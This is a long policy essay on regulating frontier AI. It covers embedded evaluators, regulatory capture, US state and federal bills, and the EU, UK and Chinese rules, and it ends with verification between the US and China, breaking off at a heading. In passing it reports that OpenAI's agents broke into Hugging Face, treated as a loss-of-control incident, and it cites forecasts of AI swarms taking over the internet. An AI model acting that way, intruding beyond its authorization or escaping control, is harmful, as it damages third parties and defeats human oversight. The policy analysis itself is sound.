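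Diario TI points out that the memo relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role. This exposes it to antitrust law more than Amodei's plan, because a ceiling on quality that competitors set together is close to the kind of agreement courts refuse to excuse. OpenAI also supports legislation. Asked about the bills before Congress, Lehane said the company would back "whatever we can get through."

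Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation", VandeHei and Allen report. Microsoft had been present for the accord two months earlier but had not signed it.

### What access embedded evaluators have been given

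All these rules depend on somebody outside the company knowing what happens inside it. In September Amodei promised a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check training as well as finished models, report incidents and verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI later made a similar promise.

Anthropic then invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. WPXI reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. A regulator deciding whether to impose a speed limit would want such a figure. Diario TI, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the original promise excellent, concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the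 Frontier Essay* that the need to protect trade secrets has kept the companies from giving evaluators the full access of an employee.

Trade secrets need not rule out the idea. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, routinely read confidential accounts. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects that banks let examiners in because the law requires it. He thinks evaluators without state backing would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since someone who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their salary will eventually apply for a job there.

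METR's record is better than this suggests. Its investigators contradicted OpenAI's first account of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Joe Benton left Anthropic to join METR rather than the other way round. But OpenAI had invited the investigators in, and a company can stop inviting people who embarrass it.

Money and family ties make the arrangement look worse. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large gives Accenture a strong reason to soften any criticism of Anthropic.

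Amodei's November principles would address part of the problem by making access compulsory and having the government license testers. It would help more if the government also chose the testers and paid them with fees collected from the companies. The American regulator of national banks already works this way and charges larger banks more.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that should restrain them, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually seek out regulation because the state can keep competitors out when they cannot do so alone. A few firms each gain a lot from such a rule and will spend heavily to get it, while millions of customers each lose too little to oppose it. One of his examples was the board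 that regulated American airlines, which had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's successors added the idea of raising rivals' costs. A company may welcome an expensive rule if it hurts competitors more. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this to embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has accepted for itself and wants the law to impose on everyone else. The newspaper also sees Amodei as both figures in the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their own sales.

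Sacks wrote that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A hypothetical fixed cost of $100 million would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and half of revenue for one with $200 million.

The request for a waiver makes critics more suspicious. Ferguson thought combining regulation with a waiver sounded like "moat digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a few companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that every part of the September plan would benefit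 Anthropic.

The conduct these critics describe would look the same if Amodei were entirely sincere, because a company that wants to be careful without losing its place in the market will also adopt a precaution and then ask the state to impose it on everyone. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the safety worries are "very genuinely held" but still sees a conflict of interest. Knowing a company's motives therefore does very little to settle the charge of regulatory capture, which has to be judged by what the rules would do.

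The administration's objections are also hard to reconcile. Sacks says the rules would entrench the largest companies, while Trump has said that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule could have either effect, depending on how strict it was, but probably not both.

### Who would pay

Amodei's plan would exempt small developers, which answers most of what Sacks says about custom models, since a business usually makes one by adapting somebody else's model. The exemption wouldn't help a challenger about to reach the frontier, which in Stigler's theory is the company incumbents most want to stop. If each frontier developer had to pay for evaluators on the scale of Anthropic's contract with Accenture, $200 million a year would be a serious barrier. Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would remove most of that barrier. A challenger would still have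 to buy tens of thousands of chips, which keeps out far more companies than any rule Amodei has proposed would.

If lawmakers fixed the exemption threshold at today's level of capability, ordinary companies would cross it within a few years as training got cheaper. If the threshold rose with the frontier, those companies would stay exempt, but their models would eventually be as dangerous as the ones that alarmed Washington in 2026.

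The effect of a speed limit on competition is less obvious. If every company slows to half speed, a three-month lead becomes six months, because rivals take twice as long to reach the same point. Anthropic would then keep the best product for longer. But if only models that advance the frontier have to wait, only the leader is delayed, and its followers catch up. Which would happen depends on who has to wait, and Amodei has not said enough about that. Either way, customers would get better models later, which is the harm the subscribers allege in court.

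### Open-weight models

The charge of regulatory capture is strongest for open-weight models. A rule that required developers to monitor for misuse, or to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, could be affordable for Anthropic but impossible for an open-weight competitor to follow, even if nobody intended that effect.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial reason not to mind this, because open-weight models compete with theirs. Customers can run open-weight models on their own machines, often at much lower cost. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September, according to Tom's Hardware. The American Conservative complains that Amodei did not mention these competitors in his September essay.

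The usual reply is correct that open-weight models are a real danger because anyone can strip out their safeguards. But an American law cannot recall Chinese weights that people have already downloaded, and it might mainly restrict American companies that publish theirs. Customers who wanted open weights would then have even more reason to choose Chinese ones.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting companies cooperate on safety and against theft without breaking antitrust law, provided they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Independent evaluators would check each model before it was published. The public would get something in return for the exemption, and companies would find it harder to use safety as an excuse for shutting out competition. The plan would work only if some models were both good enough to compete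 with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute concedes that this range may be narrow.

### Do the proposers bind themselves?

Anthropic has itself adopted some of the measures it wants for every company, including evaluators, a short wait and a delayed training run. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could drop them if they became too expensive. Karpf had predicted this in September.

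Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop Anthropic's own training, which is better evidence of sincerity. The company knows what such a power can do, because it lost all its customers for its newest models for over two weeks in June. A firm that only wanted to handicap its rivals probably wouldn't ask for that power. Amodei does want officials to follow clear procedures, which they did not do in June.

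Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the company has pushed for minimal oversight, and its own draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. In his November essay, Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas. Stigler's theory allows for capture through either harsh or weak rules, but if Bullock is right, the greater danger is that weak federal rules will protect large companies from stricter ones, not that harsh rules will crush start-ups.

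The government could restrain the companies without relying on their advice by enforcing existing laws. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, argues that these laws cover dangerous and defective products, and Karpf wants the commission to enforce them more aggressively. Amodei agrees that companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and that obeying a new safety law should not be a defence. But he thinks liability alone is not enough. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of being sued gives it no extra reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

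## How the competition argument has fared in legislation

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, so lawmakers have also tried to set rules that frontier developers must follow beforehand. Opponents of nearly every attempt have warned that it would help a rival, whether China, another American state or a foreign company. That warning has seldom defeated a measure by itself. More often, lawmakers have kept the duties to publish and report but removed those that could stop a model.

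### President Biden's order and its repeal

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which mainly required frontier developers to report information. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training and share its safety test results, but the order gave officials no power to block the model.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order*. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the official aim. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules only in September 2024 and never made them final, so companies had little experience of the reporting burden when Trump revoked the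 order. Less than a year and a half later, Trump issued an order that asked developers for early access to their models but made participation voluntary.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed a much stronger measure, *SB 1047*, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

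OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. It argued that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over China, and that a state law might drive engineers and companies out of California. The first point was an objection only to state regulation. The second was weak because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) added that developers of open-weight models might find the requirements impossible to meet.

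Wiener had already weakened the bill by dropping a proposed new regulatory agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurs. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) did not mention China in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about curtailing innovation, but his main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

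Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. Wiener had based it on the work of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. SB 53 also omits the vetoed bill's ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

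New York's RAISE Act lost the same kind of provision. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

| Measure | Strongest duty on developers | Maximum civil penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
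| SB 1047 | Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million | Hochul had it rewritten |
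| RAISE Act, as signed | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

A law that holds a company to its own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that developers will, if necessary, submit one document to comply with the law and keep another "for real".

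### The attempts to stop state laws

In 2024 OpenAI asked for federal rules to replace state ones. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to remove the state rules without creating federal ones. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, argued that differing state rules would help China win.

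Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money so that it would satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, to shorten it to five years and to exempt some laws protecting children and artists. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the whole provision. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass a ban through the annual defence bill, but failed.

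Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order described the United States as racing adversaries for supremacy in AI. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws officials considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

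An executive order cannot override a state law, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can do that. But states can yield to pressure. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before a court had ruled on either suit, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice.

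Pressure also worked in Utah, where Republican Doug Fiefia had proposed a bill much like California's law, with added protections for children. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it, but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

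### Why preemption became the main dispute

A federal law can preempt, or override, state law by setting either a ceiling or a floor on what states require. If Congress required frontier developers to have one outside audit a year and a state required two, a ceiling would make the state's second audit unenforceable. With a floor, developers in that state would still need both audits, and the federal law would raise the standard only in states that required none.

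Preemption matters so much because Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. State laws are the only American statutes written for that purpose, so a federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules could leave the public with less protection than before. For the companies, relief from state laws is the main benefit a federal bill can offer. Legislators who want strong federal rules can therefore offer preemption in return, but those who distrust Congress fear that legislators will accept weak rules in exchange.

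The companies complain that 50 sets of rules would slow them down. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and that some might withdraw from the strictest states. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he mentioned laws that require online services to verify users' ages but limit the personal data they may collect to do so.

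That conflict is real, but it has little to do with building frontier models. The laws on frontier models are far more alike. New York copied much of California's law, and the sponsors of the main federal bill describe Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to both. A company that has written a safety framework to meet California's law has done most of the work needed to comply with New York's. The patchwork argument is therefore fairly strong for AI products in general but weak for the few developers that the frontier laws cover.

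A ceiling would also freeze the rules while the technology changes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the same panel. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Amodei, who campaigned against the 2025 moratorium, also prefers a floor.

### The bills before Congress

The most developed federal proposal began as a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. Their Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, though states could still have regulated how people use those systems. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption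 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze to challenge many kinds of state laws in court. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new obligations in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for children. Nat Purser, of a research institute that promotes AI audits, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" from Congress in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

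The duties increase with the size of the developer, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit.
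- A developer with revenue above $5 billion that has spent at least $10 billion must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time.

The spending thresholds partly address the criticism that regulation protects the largest companies, because a challenger could get quite close to the frontier before it had to pay for continuous checks.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. If this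 had been law in June, the administration probably could not have used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market overnight unless it had given a different reason.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident, since its reporting duty covers loss of control and applies to unreleased models. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, used the competition argument to support the bill, saying that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Obernolte also presented the bill as a way to keep America in the lead.

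The bill never left committee. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) found that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

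The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that changes the FRONTIER Act's standards from a maximum to a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version adds audits and disclosures on recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In less than 18 months, the leading preemption proposal had narrowed from a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a rule that overrides only weaker state laws.

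Other bills differ widely in how much they would slow developers:

- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Their definition includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Existing models can already do both, so the effect would depend on how many of the listed criteria a model had to meet.
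- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would make developers of powerful models keep a way to shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control.
- Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been working on a bill whose text they had not released by mid-September.

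On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on whether to override state laws. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. They are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a bill needs some Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's consent. His March 2026 framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with Trahan's floor.

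### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. Concerns about competitiveness shaped both sets of rules. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. They settled for extra duties that apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

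The argument returned after Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the main parts of the Act. The Commission first refused, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

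In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had wanted start dates that depended on when the standards were ready, but the negotiators chose fixed ones. They also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

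The deal left the main duties on frontier developers in place. Since August 2025, companies offering the most capable models in Europe have had to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report incidents. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply, while Meta refused, saying that Europe was on the wrong path. The competitiveness campaign therefore mostly gave relief to companies that use or sell AI for particular purposes, and did little for those racing to build the most capable model. An American developer cannot use competition as a reason to be exempt from the European rules, because its rivals face the same rules when they sell in Europe.

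### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Ministers intended to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to make the body now called the AI Security Institute independent of government.

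British ministers had not introduced a bill to regulate frontier AI by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they were delaying it to align with the Trump administration and because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That same month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Ministers later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which added another point of dispute.

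Britain has few frontier developers of its own that regulation could hold back, so the race to build the best model explains little of this delay. Ministers were competing for investment and the US government's goodwill. A country in that position can lose by regulating first, even if every country would gain from common rules. This may be why the present prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked for a global pact.

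### China regulates too

China has binding rules on AI, though people who say that regulation would let China win seldom mention them. Its measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Companies must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models with at least 2,000 questions and make sure the models refuse at least 95% of those they are supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

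These rules cause delay. Baidu, a Chinese search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after receiving approval. According to Epoch AI's figures, however, Chinese developers did not fall steadily further behind American ones, so requiring advance approval for public services is evidently compatible with rapid progress.

The Chinese case is weaker evidence about the rules that petitioners want. Chinese regulators are mostly concerned with political content and social order. The 2023 measures exempt research and models that the public cannot use, so a developer can train any model and use it internally without approval. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules.

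Chinese officials have also weighed safety against growth. The first draft of the 2023 measures would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the final version requires only that they take effective steps to improve it. A general AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not in the national legislature's plan for 2025. Chinese officials can cite competition with the United States as a reason to avoid regulation, just as American officials can cite competition with China.

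### What the rules cost

Most published estimates cover much more than frontier models. The table includes one by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often criticises technology regulation.

| Who produced the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2024 | Work by all developers on the reports that Biden's order required | About 5,000 hours a year |
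| CCIA, 2025 | Gain to the federal budget from overriding state AI laws | About $600 billion through 2035 |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | Cost of the proposed AI Act to Europe's economy | €31 billion over five years |
| European Commission, 2025 | Administrative savings from its whole package of changes to digital laws | Up to €5 billion by 2029 |

CCIA's total is the largest figure and the least reliable. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects if companies adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is almost no help in judging SB 53, which affects only a few developers. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the €31 billion figure applied the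 cost of the high-risk rules to AI investment in general.

Only the Commerce Department's estimate concerns frontier developers alone. The department estimated that a year's reporting by the entire industry would take 5,000 hours, which would cost $1 million at an assumed $200 an hour. That is about 0.2% of the roughly $490 million that Epoch AI estimated xAI spent on training Grok 4, released in 2025.

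The FRONTIER Act would cost more. A company that barely reached the top tier would already be spending an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development. A contract as large as Anthropic's with Accenture would add only about 6% to that, and the bill would probably require far less.

Delay could cost more than paperwork. If the same company had to stop all development for 30 days, it would waste up to $270 million, though usually less because its staff and chips could do other work. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act as signed impose no waiting period, and companies kept releasing models every few weeks after SB 53 took effect. The best-known delays in Europe came from other laws. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU about two months late in 2023 because of questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and Meta withheld some models in 2024, blaming uncertainty over European rules on personal data.

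These laws place little burden on developers, partly because legislators removed the provisions that might have stopped a release. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could delay a model for 90 days, nearly half of a seven-month lead over China. But the order would apply to only one developer, and the other American companies could continue their work. Since they are rarely more than a few months behind the leader, the country would lose at most the gap between its best and second-best developers.

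## Whether rival governments can agree and check each other

An American law wouldn't bind developers in China, so lasting limits on frontier AI would also need China's agreement. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI under Trump in 2026, but the talks covered risks and accidents rather than limits. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was complying, which would be difficult because software is much harder to count than missiles.

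### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before 2026, the United States and China had agreed on little on AI beyond the principle, affirmed by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in 2024, that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

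The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The day after the visit ended, the two governments announced another round of the dialogue for November and a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

The channel could be useful even if the talks produce nothing else. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI said the agents were its own. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have spent those days believing that the American government was attacking them. But InfoCom reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would share.

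Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. He repeated that America would not slow down and said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress", according to CBS News. He also said he was "not looking to open it up", because a country in the lead has no reason to. The second refusal may matter more, because a government can change its mind about speed within a week, but a system of inspections takes years to build and requires giving the other side access.

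The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, did not expect a treaty but wanted the talks to go further. It urged both governments to discuss their fears of losing control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Neither government appears to have announced an agreement from the November round by early December.

### What China's government says it wants

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal, but the government has not rejected international rules on AI. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls on developers to always keep AI under human control. Almost any government could endorse that, since the initiative does not specify who would check compliance. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with its headquarters in Shanghai.

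The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, whose editorials are not formal policy, gave the harshest reply to Amodei. Its editorial accused him of trying to shut China out of AI governance, according to Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. It also said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so even a hostile critic assumed that this risk exists.

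China's leaders seem to think the danger is further away. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese companies have less computing power and therefore expect AI to take over AI research much later than American companies do. Officials worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that discuss forbidden subjects and users who become dependent on them. Chan sees more common ground on cyberattacks and runaway systems.

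If Chan is right, China has little reason to accept a general slowdown, because a joint pause would keep it in second place to prevent a crisis it does not expect soon. A narrow deal on hacking or terrorism would require China to give up much less, and would address dangers its officials already recognise.

### Britain's proposed pact

Britain has offered to broker a wider agreement. Andy Burnham first presented the country as an honest broker in September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China.

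On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee why he was concerned. The AI Security Institute had written to him that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

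IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* describes four safeguards in what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. People would be able to spot problems in AI systems and intervene. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents. Independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits. The institute is to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

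凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis endorsed human oversight and evolving safety standards in general terms. The reported endorsement did not commit Google DeepMind to anything specific.

None of the four safeguards limits how fast anyone may develop AI, which makes the compact easier to sign. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact. The timetable is a more serious problem, because Burnham wants leaders to approve the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. By then, according to Amodei's September forecast, a swarm of agents might already be able to take over the internet. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait for the summit to act.

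### Amodei's four levels of agreement

Amodei's September essay lists possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest. The Indian Express and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express both describe the list. The last column of the table shows what the other country would have to check for each promise.

| Level | What each country promises | What the other must be able to check |
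|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will not help anyone make biological weapons | Whether models refuse such requests, including models that are not on sale |
| 2 | Powerful models undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment dangers before release | Whether the tests were honest and covered the model that the company released |
| 3 | Recursive self-improvement stays below a speed limit | How much AI is accelerating research inside every frontier developer |
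| 4 | Nobody trains more capable models | Every large stock of chips, and any secret research |

The first level needs the least trust. Neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, so each would have a reason to keep the promise even if nobody was watching. But safeguards offer little protection in the open-weight models that several Chinese companies publish, so China might have to stop some releases or make companies remove dangerous material from the training data.

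Governments already do some of what the second level involves. China requires tests of public chatbots, though mostly for political content, and British and American officials have tested Kimi K3 without China's help. But no government can test a model that another keeps secret.

The plan's timing is awkward because Amodei wants to widen America's lead over the next three to five years, partly to give both sides more room to negotiate limits later, yet he expects the danger to become acute much sooner. He could answer that the lower levels need not wait, and he welcomed the incident channel in his November essay. But on his own forecast, the speed limit might arrive after the time when it was most needed.

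### What inspectors could count

Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, America and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. Companies could train models only in audited clusters of chips, and each side would open its research to scrutiny.

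Checks would naturally start with chips because frontier training needs so many of them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American measures, would occupy roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100s for 100 days, assuming each of these 2022 chips performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. On only 1,000 hidden chips, it would take almost eight years.

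A building that uses this much electricity is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines, and Epoch AI already uses such images to track large data centres. Inspectors could then compare the chips inside with the records of the few factories able to make them. *The Closing Window* (2026), which proposes a system of international restraint, recommends tracking chips and keeping their supply chain concentrated. It also suggests the two governments tell each other where their main data centres are, as an early step to build trust.

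The threshold would have to fall as better methods reduced the computing needed for a dangerous model. More data centres would then come under inspection, and a hidden one would be easier to build.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, considers features built into the chips and separate equipment attached to them. One option, confidential computing, lets a chip certify which program it ran without revealing the data. But China would have to trust a feature in an American-designed chip. Separate devices built and examined by engineers from both countries might be more acceptable, but a device that collects enough information to catch cheating might also reveal commercial or military secrets.

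### Why a speed limit is harder to check

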